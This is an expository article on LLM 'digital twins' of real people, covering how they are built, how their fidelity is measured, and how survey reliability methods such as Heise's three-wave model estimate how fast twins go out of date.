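# How Quickly Simulated Personas and Digital Twins Diverge from the People They Copy

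## What a digital twin of a person is and how it can go out of date

A digital twin of a person is a language model that uses data about one real individual, the source person, to answer questions or act as that individual would. The persona data are the interviews, survey answers, messages or demographic facts that describe the source person. The base model is the general-purpose model, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, that turns those data into answers. Digital twins are one kind of simulated persona, a term that covers every character a language model plays, including invented ones. Unlike an invented character, a twin can be checked against a real person. That person can change after the data are collected, so a twin that matches them well one year may match them less well the next.

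### How developers build a twin

The simplest method puts the persona data in the prompt. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI voice interviewer talk with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views of society. To query a twin, the researchers put the person's whole transcript in the prompt, which contains about 6,500 words of the person's own speech on average. The prompt also includes one to four survey questions and an instruction to answer "exactly as this person would". All the twins use the same unmodified model, each with a different transcript.

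Digital twins can also be built from questionnaire answers instead of interviews. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) describes a public dataset of 2,058 Americans who answered 500 questions over four waves. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) put about 128,000 characters of those answers into each twin's prompt. Market researchers use a similar method. The prompt in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) also includes an instruction to treat the data "as behavioral evidence, not as a script to copy".

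A second method keeps the persona data in a memory store and retrieves only what is relevant to the question. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) compares four designs. The simplest gives the model 34 background facts about the respondent. The second adds a written summary of the respondent's earlier answers. The other two also search those answers for each new question. One searches by shared words and the other by similar meaning, so it can find relevant answers even when the new question is worded differently.

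Fine-tuning changes the model itself. The developer trains the base model on a person's own emails, essays or transcripts so that its numerical parameters capture some of that person's style and preferences. Some twins combine methods. In *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026), a written card prompts the twin, and the researchers can add a small set of extra weights shared by everyone in the study, an adjustment to the model's internal activity specific to one person, or both. Some fine-tuned models have not learned from the person they imitate. Park and colleagues also fine-tuned an open model, but on other participants' answers to the survey, and they still had to supply each individual's own data in the prompt.

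These choices determine how hard a twin is to update later. An operator can rewrite a prompt or add to a memory store in minutes, whereas a fine-tuned twin needs more training. Either way, somebody has to supply new data. Harry and Feng (2026) point out in *Personas Are Not People* that even systems that retrieve different parts of a persona for different questions leave the stored record unchanged. Some simulated characters have a memory that grows, but it records the character's own simulated history and adds no new information about the source person. A static twin is one whose persona data nobody has updated since it was built, and a refresh is the supply of newer information to a twin.

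### Comparing a twin with its source person

Park and colleagues took questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey. One asks for a moral view of sex before marriage and offers four answers, which run from "always wrong" through "almost always wrong" and "wrong only sometimes" to "not wrong at all". The participant picks an option. The twin's prompt contains the same four options and the participant's interview, in which the subject may never have come up, and the model has to return one of the options word for word. The twin's answer counts as correct only if it matches the participant's exactly, so a neighbouring option is a miss. When the transcript contains no direct answer, the model can often infer one. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

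In this strict sense, accuracy is the share of questions on which the twin and the person choose the same answer. Peng and colleagues use a more forgiving measure. They divide the distance between the two answers by the range of the scale and subtract the result from one. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 0.833. Scores on this measure look high even when the twin is poor, and in their studies random answers reached 0.629.

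Correlation, unlike accuracy, measures whether the people who score high on a question are also the ones whose twins score high. Suppose five people answer 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on that seven-point scale. Twins that all answer 4 have an average accuracy of 0.80 but give no information about who thinks what. Twins that answer 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 are wrong about every person, yet they have an accuracy of 0.83 and correlate perfectly. Peng and colleagues compute the correlation this way, across people and one question at a time. One can also compute it across questions within one person, which mostly rewards a twin for correctly predicting which statements nearly everybody accepts. The two kinds of figures are not comparable.

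People do not always give the same answers when asked the same questions again. Retest agreement measures how often, or how strongly, a person's answers match their earlier ones. Park and colleagues repeated everything except the interview after two weeks, and participants gave the same answers to about four in five General Social Survey questions. Dividing a twin's accuracy by the person's retest agreement gives its normalised accuracy. A twin that matches 60 answers in 100, for a person who repeats 80, scores 0.75. Fidelity, the general term for how closely a twin's answers match its source person's, therefore needs a date, since a person's answers in June and their answers two years later are different targets.

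### What twins are for, and how long each use needs one to last

How long a twin must stay faithful to the person it copies depends on its use. Nobody has measured these lifetimes, so the rough figures that follow are inferred from the uses. Survey research needs the shortest lifetime, because a social scientist who collects persona data and puts new questions to the twins within the same few weeks needs them to stay faithful only for those weeks.

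Companies also use digital twins to test products. Dina (2026), in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*, reports that the startup Simile, which Park and two teammates co-founded, reached a $2 billion valuation with twins that companies survey instead of doing real market research. The value of such a panel comes from repeated use, so it has to last for months or years, and the questions will concern products that did not exist when the source people gave their interviews.

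Agents that decide on a user's behalf have a stricter requirement. They must match the user as he or she is whenever they run, because they would act on any outdated preferences. Peng and colleagues list negotiating, working and dating among the proposed tasks, and the twin in *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* talks to a stranger and then judges that stranger as its user would. *AI YOU Town* (2026) similarly distinguishes personas with fixed traits, which suffice for a demographic type or a fictional character, from personal twins, which have to follow a person's changing preferences.

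The medical proposal has the longest gap between data and use. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a tool to help relatives who must choose treatment for a patient who cannot. A later reply to critics, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, describes the tool as a model fine-tuned on that one patient's data, a "digital psychological twin". The data may be years old by the time anyone consults the model. However, the older, population-based predictor on which the proposal builds aims to follow the values the patient held when last able to decide. If the personalized tool has the same aim, the values it has to predict no longer change.

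### The engineering term and the quarrel over it

The term "digital twin" comes from engineering. It emerged around 2010 from planning work at NASA, where it meant a simulation that used sensor readings to mirror the life of one particular aircraft. The National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) defines a digital twin by a loop in which data from the physical object keep updating the virtual one, and the virtual one informs decisions about the physical one. The loop may run in real time, as in the control of a wind farm, or more slowly, as when engineers update the twin of an aircraft engine after a flight.

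Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026), in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, argue that the borrowed term "digital twin" misdescribes language models of people. They also argue that it does harm, because a grieving family or a patient's relatives may mistake the output for the person's own voice. They read "twin" as a claim of strong similarity, which can be understood in several ways. The least demanding, behaviourist reading requires the output to be so close to what the person would say that people who know the person cannot tell the difference. As evidence that models fall short of this, they cite a 2024 experiment with a model fine-tuned on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writings, in which experts on Dennett and readers of a philosophy blog could largely tell his real answers from the model's.

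Under a representational reading, the system must also draw on all the information underlying a person's identity and act as one coherent agent at work, at home and among friends. But written records cover only a small part of a person's life, and developers tend to configure systems separately for each task. The phenomenal reading also requires conscious experience resembling the person's, which Annoni and colleagues think current models almost certainly lack. They conclude that the label is inappropriate because the systems don't meet even the weakest reading.

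The weakest reading also has the least evidence behind it. It rests on one philosopher and one model that is now old, and a better model could overturn it. The phenomenal test is secure enough, but a company that wants to predict purchases doesn't need its digital twins to pass it.

The missing data link plays only a small part in Annoni and colleagues' case against the term. In their history of it, they write that an engineering twin needs continuous data streams that reflect changes in real time, so a car's dashboard display qualifies and a static three-dimensional model does not, however precise. But none of their three tests requires such a stream. They come closest when they remark, under the behaviourist test, that people change while a trained model stays the same, which leaves a "frozen snapshot" and some doubt about which version of the person it should reflect. A live data feed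 would therefore not be enough to justify the term on their account.

This seems a missed opportunity, because the data condition alone would disqualify every static twin without any theory of agency or consciousness. Developers can also address this objection. Annoni and colleagues call the mismatch between a changing person and a static model unavoidable, which is true of trained parameters left alone but not of a prompt or a memory store, which an operator can change at will. If an engine's twin can wait until the end of a flight for new data, a person's twin that gets a new interview every year would seem to satisfy the data half of the National Academies' definition.

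### Four causes of a gap

A twin and its source person can disagree for four reasons, and each keeps its own time.

No set of inputs captures a person in full, so every twin has some starting error. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calls every twin "by design a lossy representation". The journalist who wrote Scientific American's *I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent. Here’s What Happened Next* questioned his own twin a week after his interview. It correctly answered whether his family had dogs when he was a child, though he had mentioned only their current dogs. When he asked for an embarrassing memory, it described him falling onto a table of snacks at a college party. This never happened, and a week is too short for ageing to explain the error.

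Some errors that look like change over time can be present from the start. Harry and Feng stress that the same person behaves differently with colleagues and with friends, and that a fixed persona contains no information about which side of that person a situation brings out. They prove, under two stated assumptions, that adding detail to the persona cannot fix this. It is unclear how much this matters in practice, since in their own tests the person-specific signal was near zero for every system, including their proposed alternative. Still, a twin built from what someone says about work may answer questions about family wrongly from the first day, and an observer who first checks it a year later could easily attribute those errors to the passage of time.

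People change gradually over time, and more abruptly when something significant happens to them. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, distinguishes a person's dispositions and memories, which a developer can copy, from the process by which experience changes the person, which a static twin lacks. He conjectures that the base model and the copied dispositions matter most in short tests, and that over long periods the missing process of change reveals the clone to be a copy. In his view, the best clone would diverge from the original "as the original would have diverged from itself". This standard is more lenient than matching the person's actual answers, but it is hard to apply because nobody can observe how the person would have changed in other circumstances.

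The base model changes on the supplier's release schedule, whether or not the person has changed. Park and colleagues ran their 2024 interviews first on GPT-4o and later on Claude Opus 5.5. When the prompt held only demographic facts, the older model's answers were nearly as varied as those of real people, while the newer model's answers clustered together. (The first analysis also used a more elaborate prompt design, so the model may not account for every difference between the two sets of results.) An operator who switches models can therefore alter a thousand twins at once without changing any persona data.

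A digital twin can drift within an hour during a long conversation, and this drift is measured in turns. In *Stable Personas* (2026), personas kept describing themselves the same way on questionnaires, but observers' ratings of how strongly the persona showed in the conversation fell between the sixth and eighteenth turns. The observers were language models and may have judged longer transcripts differently, so the measurement could account for part of the decline. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) distinguishes this drift from variation between separate conversations, and both from whether the persona was accurate to begin with. The distinction matters in practice because repeating the full persona during the conversation, which reduced drift in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), also preserves any errors in the persona.

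Researchers cannot tell from a single comparison of twin and person how much each of these causes adds to the gap unless the study's design holds some of them constant. The main test by Park and colleagues largely does this. Participants gave their interviews and first survey answers in the same wave of the study, which leaves little room for change in the person, and each prompt carries at most four questions, which leaves little room for drift. The remaining gap is mostly starting error, for one base model. If the researchers put the same questions to the same people today, and to the 2024 twins at the end of a long conversation on a newer model, all four causes would affect the result.

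## Separating real change from noisy answers

People sometimes change their minds, but they also give inconsistent answers when their views haven't changed. Someone who hesitates between "almost always wrong" and "wrong only sometimes" may choose one in June and the other in July without reconsidering the subject. Researchers who count every changed answer as a change of view will conclude that digital twins go out of date within weeks, while those who attribute every change to carelessness will conclude that twins last forever. Any estimate of how quickly a twin ages therefore has to separate real changes of view from inconsistent answers. Survey researchers developed ways to do this decades before digital twins existed.

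### Why one retest is not enough

Measurement theory treats an answer as the sum of a true score and error. The true score is the person's underlying position, roughly the average answer she would give if she could answer many times without remembering her earlier answers. Error comes from things like misreading the question or choosing arbitrarily between neighbouring options. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's answers that comes from differences in their true scores. True-score stability is the correlation between people's true scores on two dates.

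Suppose the errors are random, so that a person's error today has no connection with her error next time. Errors then widen the spread of answers on both dates but add nothing to what the two sets of answers have in common. This pulls the correlation between the two sets below the true-score stability, and the factor by which it does so is the reliability:

retest correlation = reliability × true-score stability

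(If reliability differs between the two dates, the square root of the product of the two reliabilities takes its place.)

A single retest gives one correlation, but the equation has two unknowns, reliability and stability. Rudinger et al. (1993) give the example of a retest correlation of 0.60, which can indicate high reliability and lower stability or the reverse. If reliability is 0.95, stability is about 0.63 and people have changed considerably, whereas if reliability is 0.63, stability is about 0.95 and they have hardly changed. A twin built at the first date would be badly out of date in the first case and still nearly current in the second.

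Repeating the questions before people have had time to change rules out real change, but people remember what they said. Someone who repeats a remembered answer also repeats any error in it, so the errors are no longer independent and the correlation comes out too high. A longer interval weakens memory but gives people time to change.

### Heise's three waves

The sociologist David Heise published a way out in 1969, in *Separating Reliability and Stability in Test-Retest Correlation*. It requires asking the same people the same question three times. Write r₁₂ for the correlation between the first and second waves of answers, r₂₃ for the second and third, and r₁₃ for the first and third, and write s for the corresponding true-score stabilities. If reliability is the same at each wave, then

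r₁₂ = reliability × s₁₂

r₂₃ = reliability × s₂₃

r₁₃ = reliability × s₁₂ × s₂₃

The last line holds if change works like a chain, in which a person's position at the third wave depends on her position at the second and on nothing earlier. Multiplying the first two lines and dividing by the third cancels the stabilities, and dividing the third line by the second cancels everything except s₁₂:

reliability = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃

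s₁₂ = r₁₃ / r₂₃

The method works because noise lowers every correlation by the same factor, however far apart the waves are, while real change accumulates. For example, if three waves are two years apart, with r₁₂ and r₂₃ both 0.70 and r₁₃ 0.66, reliability is 0.70 × 0.70 / 0.66, or about 0.74, and two-year stability is 0.66 / 0.70, or about 0.94. The four-year correlation would have been 0.70 if nobody had really changed, and 0.49 if the answers had contained no noise. The observed 0.66 is close to 0.70, so most of what looked like inconsistency after two years was noise. The calculation is now routine, and the *heise* function in R Documentation returns the reliability and all three stabilities from a table of answers.

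The best-known estimates for American opinion come from General Social Survey (GSS) panels that questioned the same people three times at two-year intervals. Hout and Hastings (2012), in *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items*, applied a version of Heise's model to 265 questions and found reliabilities above 0.85 for 80 of them and at least 0.70 for another 84, so 62% reached 0.70. In their 2016 article, *Reliability of the core items in the General Social Survey*, which used panels running to 2014 and 293 questions, the share fell to 45%. Facts about demography and religion were generally more reliable than opinions. Questions on discrimination and racial stereotypes made up most of the 15 with reliabilities below 0.40. *Estimating Reliability in Cross-National Longitudinal Survey Measures* cites Alwin's 2007 averages, which show a similar divide, with 0.85 for factual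 questions and 0.66 to 0.68 for the others.

These figures limit how closely any twin can match people's answers. Even a twin that reproduced every person's true score exactly would correlate with their single answers only at the square root of the reliability, which is 0.63 for a question with a reliability of 0.40. A low correlation on such a question is therefore weak evidence that the twin is inaccurate, however old the twin is.

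### Where the three-wave estimate goes wrong

Heise's formulas are simple because they assume a lot, including that reliability stays constant. In 1970 Wiley and Wiley instead assumed a constant amount of error, which allows reliability to rise or fall as real differences between people widen or narrow. Valera's *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability* applied both methods to a knowledge test that 74 adults took before a family-planning course and twice afterwards. Such a course may well change how much people's knowledge varies, in which case the same amount of error makes up a different share of the total variation.

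*Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* (a simplex is the chain model described above) reports from real and simulated data that sampling variation in these estimates can be very large, especially where stability is low, and that small departures from the chain can bias the reliability estimate badly. In the worked example, if r₁₃ had been 0.63 instead of 0.66, an ordinary sampling error even with a thousand people, reliability would be 0.78 and stability 0.90. At 0.69, they would be 0.71 and 0.99. The loss of stability over two years, which is what matters for a twin, would be about 10% in the first case and 1% in the second. Some of the two-year stability estimates from the GSS panels reach 1.04, which is impossible for a true correlation.

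Heise's formula can mistake change that reverses itself for noise. Suppose a man had a job in 2008, none in 2010 and a job again in 2012. His circumstances changed twice, but because his first and third answers match, the formula treats the middle one as noise. This seems to have happened in the GSS panels, where unemployment status, hours worked and weeks worked had lower reliability than most questions about work. Hout and Hastings attribute this to the recession of 2007 to 2009 and the slow recovery. A twin built from the man's 2010 answers would have been wrong about him by 2012, but the formula would have classed his employment as stable and poorly measured.

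### A curve that levels off

Three waves also don't show what happens later. If true-score stability is 0.94 over each two-year interval and the chain continues indefinitely, stability falls to about 0.56 after twenty years and 0.31 after forty, and eventually approaches zero. *Stability coefficients in longitudinal studies* (1993) shows that the exponential curve long used in research on personality and intelligence is equivalent to this kind of chain model with constant reliability.

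There is good reason to doubt that people drift without limit. Replication Index's *The Hierarchy of Consistency Revisited* (2019) points to influences that never change, such as a person's genes, and notes that with such influences retest correlations approach a level above zero. Anusic and Schimmack (2016), in *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being*, introduced a model for combining longitudinal studies that allows for this. Its curve can be written as

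r(t) = reliability × [(1 − c) + c × sᵗ]

where r(t) is the retest correlation after t years. At t = 0 the bracket equals one, so the curve starts at the reliability, the correlation one would see if people answered twice with no time to change and no memory of the first answer. The parameter c is the share of the reliable variation that is open to change, and 1 − c is the share that is permanent. The parameter s is the yearly stability of the changeable part alone. If s is 0.9, nine-tenths of the correlation in that part survives each year. As the years pass sᵗ shrinks towards zero, and the curve settles at reliability × (1 − c).

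For personality, *Open SOEP No Significant Personality Change over 12 Years* (2019), a post on Schimmack's own blog, Replication Index, puts the permanent share at about 70% of the reliable variation, which makes c about 0.30. The table below combines that share with the reliability of 0.74 from the worked example and a yearly stability of 0.89 for the changeable part, chosen so the two curves agree at the start. The table's figures are illustrative and do not come from any panel.

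| Years since first answer | Retest correlation, chain model | Retest correlation, curve with a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| 40 | 0.23 | 0.52 |

The two models are indistinguishable after four years, which is when a three-wave panel with two-year gaps ends. Replication Index notes that three waves cannot separate lasting traits from passing states, and that few personality studies have four. The choice of curve makes no practical difference for a company that surveys its twins for two years, but it matters a great deal for a patient whose relatives consult a model trained on emails from twenty years earlier.

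The two models diverge much sooner if the changeable part changes quickly. Suppose its correlation with itself falls to 0.30 over two years, as it might for a state that usually lasts some months. True-score stability over two years is then 0.79. But with three waves of answers, Heise's formulas would give a stability of 0.92 and a reliability of 0.64, when the actual reliability is 0.74. The formulas count most of the real change as noise because it happens before the second wave, and little more is added between the second and the third.

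### Two weeks compared with two years

The two-week retest by Park and colleagues tests how much people change in the short run, because 131 of its questions match ones whose reliability Hout and Hastings had estimated from the GSS panels. The comparison uses latent correlations, which estimate how strongly two underlying positions agree when people can express them only by picking from a few options. The two-week correlations averaged 0.81, and the reliability estimates averaged 0.73.

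A retest correlation is reliability multiplied by stability, and stability cannot exceed one. If the reliability of these questions is 0.73, any change in opinions over the two weeks would have pushed the retest correlation below 0.73. It was higher, and the same was true of 108 of the 131 questions individually. The results therefore show no sign that opinions shifted within two weeks, which is reassuring because Park and colleagues use the two-week retest as the benchmark for what a twin could achieve.

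However, dividing 0.81 by 0.73 gives a stability of 1.11, which is above the maximum of 1, so the two figures cannot measure quite the same thing. Park and colleagues suggest that some participants remembered their first answers, or that filling in a form online makes people more consistent. Another possibility, suggested by the curve with a floor, is that a mood or worry lasting a month raised agreement across two weeks, while a panel with two-year gaps would count it as noise. Under any of these explanations, some real change could have gone unnoticed because something else raised the correlation by more than the change lowered it.

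The results for individual topics also call for some caution. The two-week figure exceeded the panel estimate by 0.18 for questions on gender and family and by 0.15 for confidence in the leaders of institutions. Remembered answers or a passing state might have raised the two-week figure on these topics. For two questions about family origin, the two-week figure was lower than the panel estimate, at 0.85 against 0.98. Family origin doesn't change in two weeks, so that gap must come from differences between the two surveys or their samples. Similar differences could account for part of the gaps in the other direction.

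### How a static twin falls behind

The same algebra gives an expected rate of ageing for a static twin. After some years, a person's true score is partly what it was and partly new. In standardised units, the later true score equals the stability multiplied by the earlier true score, plus a new component that has no correlation with the earlier one. The twin's answers stay where they were. If they have no correlation with the new component either, then all they share with the later person is what they shared with the earlier one, reduced by the stability. Noise in the person's answers lowers the twin's score equally at both dates, provided reliability has not changed, so it needs no term of its own:

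expected fidelity = starting correlation × true-score stability

On questions with ordered answer scales, the best-informed prompted twins of Park and colleagues had a latent correlation of 0.64 with their source people. If two-year stability is 0.94, as in the worked example, the expected correlation after two years is 0.64 × 0.94, or about 0.60. That stability is realistic. When Park and colleagues sorted 121 of their questions by two-year stability in the GSS panels, the middle third lay between 0.92 and 0.96. The source people's own two-week retest correlation on the ordered questions was 0.76, and over two years it would have fallen to about 0.71. Both two-year figures are inferences from how people change, because nobody has followed these twins for two years.

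On these numbers, the twin's initial inaccuracy is a much larger problem than ageing. The twin starts 0.12 below the person's own consistency and loses another 0.04 in two years. For a question with a two-year stability of 0.70, the loss would be 0.19, making ageing the larger problem.

This calculation holds only if the twin's errors are unrelated to how the person later changes, and even small violations matter. When stability is 0.94, about 12% of the variation in later true scores is new, meaning that earlier true scores don't predict it. A twin whose answers correlate at 0.10 with this new component would gain about 0.03 in fidelity. Its fidelity after two years would then be 0.63, almost what it was at the start. A correlation of −0.10 would lower it to 0.57.

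Violations are easy to imagine in both directions. Suppose a student describes devout parents, a religious fiancé and a job offer in her home town, and her twin answers questions on religion more conservatively than she does. Those answers are wrong today, but if she marries, moves home and grows more devout, the twin will become more accurate without being changed. Or suppose a man is interviewed in the week he loses his job, and his twin reproduces the pessimism about the economy that he also expresses in that week's survey. The twin could score well at first, then lose accuracy faster than the formula predicts as his mood lifts and its answers stay pessimistic.

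Anusic and Schimmack divide the variation between people into a permanent part and a changeable part. If a twin captures only the permanent part, its correlation with the people it copies does not fall over time. Under the assumptions of the table above, a twin that captures only the changeable part loses 20% of its correlation in two years, compared with 6% for a twin that captures both parts in proportion. A two-hour life story may well contain more of what is permanent in a person than a page of last week's opinions. If so, personas built from interviews would stay accurate longer, but no study has tested this.

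The formula also applies only to correlations. If everyone in a sample becomes more tolerant by the same amount (a mean-level change), their order stays the same, so the twins' correlation with them doesn't change even though many of the twins' answers are now wrong. Exact-match accuracy reflects such a shift, but it doesn't shrink in proportion to stability, because part of it comes from questions that nearly everyone keeps answering the same way.

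### How normalised accuracy can conceal decay

Normalised accuracy, which is the twin's accuracy divided by the person's own retest agreement, is a reasonable measure when the twin is new and the retest follows within a week or two. People may remember their first answers, which would inflate retest agreement, but this would only make the twin look slightly less accurate than it is.

The ratio hides a twin's decline when an evaluator measures both numbers over the same long interval. In the example above, the new twin's correlation is 0.64 and the person's retest is 0.76, a ratio of 0.84. Two years later the twin has fallen to 0.60 and the person's agreement with her original answers to 0.71, but the ratio is still 0.84. The same stability multiplies both correlations, so it cancels whatever its size. After twenty years on the chain model, the twin's correlation would be about 0.36 and the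 person's about 0.42, and an evaluator who reported only the ratio would find no decline in the twin.

Exact-match scores can mislead in the same way. If a twin's matches fall from 60 answers in 100 to 57 while the person's own repeats fall from 80 to 76, the twin's score, which is the first number divided by the second, stays at 0.75. If the twin has mainly captured people's permanent traits, its correlation with the person's answers holds steady while the person's agreement with her own earlier answers declines. The ratio then rises, and the twin appears to improve over time.

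This happens because a person's agreement with her answers from two years ago reflects both change and noise, and the division was meant to remove only noise. An evaluator can avoid the problem by asking her the questions twice at the later date, two weeks apart, and dividing by the agreement between those two sets of answers. If she is as consistent as before, the divisor is again 0.76 and the score drops from 0.84 to 0.79. Reporting the undivided figure next to the ratio would also show the decay.

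Even a ratio computed over two weeks is easy to over-interpret. Park and colleagues divided twin accuracy by retest accuracy for each third of the 121 questions and got 0.92 for the least stable third, 0.87 for the middle and 0.91 for the most stable. Their conclusion that twins are proportionately about as accurate on changeable matters as on settled ones is true of new twins, but the formula predicts that this will change as the twins age. Two-year stabilities in the least stable third range from 0.69 to 0.92, so twins would lose between 8% and 31% of their correlation on those questions in two years, compared with no more than 4% on the most stable third. Twins that started out equally good on both would then be clearly worse on the least stable third, but a ratio based on people's own retests over the same two years would still show no difference.

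## How accurate twins are when new and when tested on later answers

How much accuracy a twin can lose with age depends on how accurate it was when new, and researchers have reported very different figures for that. On survey questions with ordered answers, Park and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between twins and the people they copy. Peng and colleagues, who also gave their twins a great deal of text about each person, found an average correlation of 0.20. Twins start out accurate enough for ageing to matter if 0.64 is typical, but they have little accuracy to lose if 0.20 is.

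### The 1,052 interview twins

In the November 2026 revision of their study, Park and colleagues compared five versions of each twin that differed only in their persona data. One had demographic facts, one had a short self-description written by the participant, and the other three had the participant's survey answers, interview transcript, or both. Claude Opus 5.5 produced the answers for all five. The researchers removed the General Social Survey (GSS) questions being tested from the survey data in the prompt. For personality, they removed every question about the trait the twin had to predict.

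They scored the twins on 150 GSS questions, on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and on five economic games played for real money. The first row below shows the results of predicting the sample's most common answer, or its average, for every person.

| Basis of the prediction | GSS, exact matches | Big Five, average error on a 1–5 scale | Games, average error on a 0–1 scale |
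|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for everyone | 59.3% | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Self-written paragraph | 59.7% | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% | 0.30 | 0.21 |

On the GSS, demographic facts make a twin about one percentage point more accurate than a guess that ignores the person. Interview and survey answers together raise accuracy 13.5 points above that guess. When people retake the survey, they match their own earlier answers at a rate 20.2 points above it. The best prompted twins therefore close about two-thirds of the gap between the guess and people's own consistency.

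Randomly deleting 80% of each interview transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The researchers estimate that an interview states the answer to about one in ten scored questions and gives some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For the other half, the model presumably answers with what is usual among similar people.

Fine-tuning an open model on other participants' data, including their answers to the tested questions, raised accuracy slightly further, to 75.2%. Decision trees, a much simpler statistical method, reached 72.6% using demographic facts and other survey answers. Both methods need a group of people who have already answered the question being predicted. More impressively, the prompted twins matched the decision trees without seeing any study participant's answers to the tested questions.

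The Big Five results also improved with richer data, although the correlations overstate the twins' accuracy. Demographic twins had a correlation of 0.73 with their source people and combined twins 0.86, against 0.95 for people's own retest. Yet the demographic twins' average error was no smaller than that of giving everyone the sample average. The correlations are probably high because they are calculated across the five traits within each person, so much of a twin's score comes from rating itself as more agreeable than neurotic, as most people do. (In the sample that Toubia collected, the averages on these traits were 4.00 and 2.71.) The errors in the table are a better guide, and by that measure the combined twins close about half of the gap to the retest.

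In the games, participants decided, for example, how much money to share with a stranger or put into a common pot. The interviews and surveys did not help the twins predict these decisions. No version of the twins did clearly better than the sample average, and the twins with survey data tracked individual differences less closely than the demographic twins did. Park and colleagues attribute the failure to the twins choosing too much like someone who only wants to maximise earnings. They suggest that what people say about their values may not show how they behave when money is at stake.

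The most quoted figure for these twins, 85%, comes from the 2024 version of the study and is now out of date. It is the interview twins' normalised accuracy, which is their accuracy divided by how consistently people repeated their own answers when retested, not the share of answers the twins got right. In the revision, this ratio is 0.87 for interview twins and 0.92 for the combined ones. A ratio of 0.85 is less remarkable than it sounds, because giving everyone the most common answer already scores 0.75.

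The new figures also warrant some caution because the original preregistration did not include the survey, combined and fine-tuned versions, and because several researchers now have a financial interest in companies that sell simulations of people. They designed the study and collected the data before founding those companies, but made the revisions afterwards.

### The Twin-2K-500 twins and 19 new studies

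Toubia tested twins of 2,058 people on 17 tasks, most of them classic experiments on biases in judgement. Another task asked whether the person would buy each of 40 products at a given price. Scoring gave partial credit for near misses. The twins scored 71.7%, people's own answers in a retest two to four weeks apart scored 81.7%, and random answers scored 59.2%. The twins' normalised accuracy was 88%, close to Park's figure, but random answers would have had 72%. The twins' score was a little over halfway from the random score to the retest score. The study had no demographic version for comparison.

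Many of the errors came from twins using more knowledge or reasoning than people did. In one experiment, people see a high or low number before estimating how many African countries belong to the United Nations, and that number pulls their estimates up or down. Nearly 99% of the twins gave the correct answer, 54, so the effect disappeared. In another, about 45% of people but only 4% of the twins refused a vaccine that carried a smaller risk of death than the disease.

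Peng and colleagues then invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The twins' average accuracy was 0.748. Twins given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and the base model with no information about the person scored 0.734. The correlations differed more, at 0.197, 0.145 and 0.080 respectively, but even the highest is low. The researchers also tried other base models, shorter persona summaries and fine-tuning, and the highest average correlation was 0.232.

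Ageing cannot explain these low figures, because Toubia collected the persona data in early 2025 and the first results of the new studies came out the same year. Noise in people's answers must account for some of the shortfall, but it cannot account for all of it. The new studies had no retest, so nobody knows how consistent people would have been on these outcomes, but even a reliability of 0.40 would allow a correlation of up to 0.63.

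The persona data seems to have shifted the base model's answers too little. Peng and colleagues measured the distance between sets of answers as a fraction of the answer scale. The twins' answers were 0.252 from those of their own source people, 0.175 from those of the model with no personal information, and only 0.132 from those of the demographic twins. The twins also differed less from one another than the people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

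### Why the two results differ

Part of the disagreement is about measurement. Peng and colleagues note that Park's earlier correlations ran across questions within each person, whereas theirs run across people on each question, which is a harder test. This was a fair objection in 2025, but the revision of Park's paper reports latent correlations between twins and participants of 0.64 on ordered questions and 0.76 on yes-or-no questions. Latent correlations tend to be somewhat higher than ordinary ones, but that is unlikely to explain a threefold gap between the two studies.

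Park and colleagues also ran several of Peng's tests on their own twins. For 200 participants, they checked whether each twin agreed more with its source person or with a generic simulation that had no information about the person. Demographic twins failed this test, as Peng's had, agreeing with the generic simulation on 75% of answers and with the person on 61%. The combined twins passed, agreeing with the generic simulation on 64% and with the person on 73%. On a similar test for stereotyping, the combined twins agreed with the person more often than with a prediction based only on demographics, but only by 3.6 percentage points.

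These results show that a base model does not necessarily override the persona data, but they don't refute Peng's findings. The replication applied Peng's measures to GSS questions and did not test Park's twins on Peng's 164 outcomes. Nobody seems to have tested both kinds of twin on the same questions.

The choice of questions probably matters most. The two studies agree wherever their questions are alike. In Park's economic games, as in many of Peng's experiments, rich persona data added nothing to demographic facts and the twins behaved too rationally. On the GSS, by contrast, the survey twins had the participant's other answers to the same survey, and opinions on religion, family and politics predict one another fairly well. The decision trees reached 72.6% without a language model, which is further evidence that these answers are related.

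Peng's twins had to answer questions less closely related to their persona data. Most of that data came from personality scales, cognitive tests and economic choices, while the new studies covered topics such as hiring algorithms and online advertising. When the data was relevant to the outcome, the twins could do well. On a question about feeling a lack of control, which resembles several personality and mood scales in the data, the correlation was 0.555, compared with 0.105 for demographic twins.

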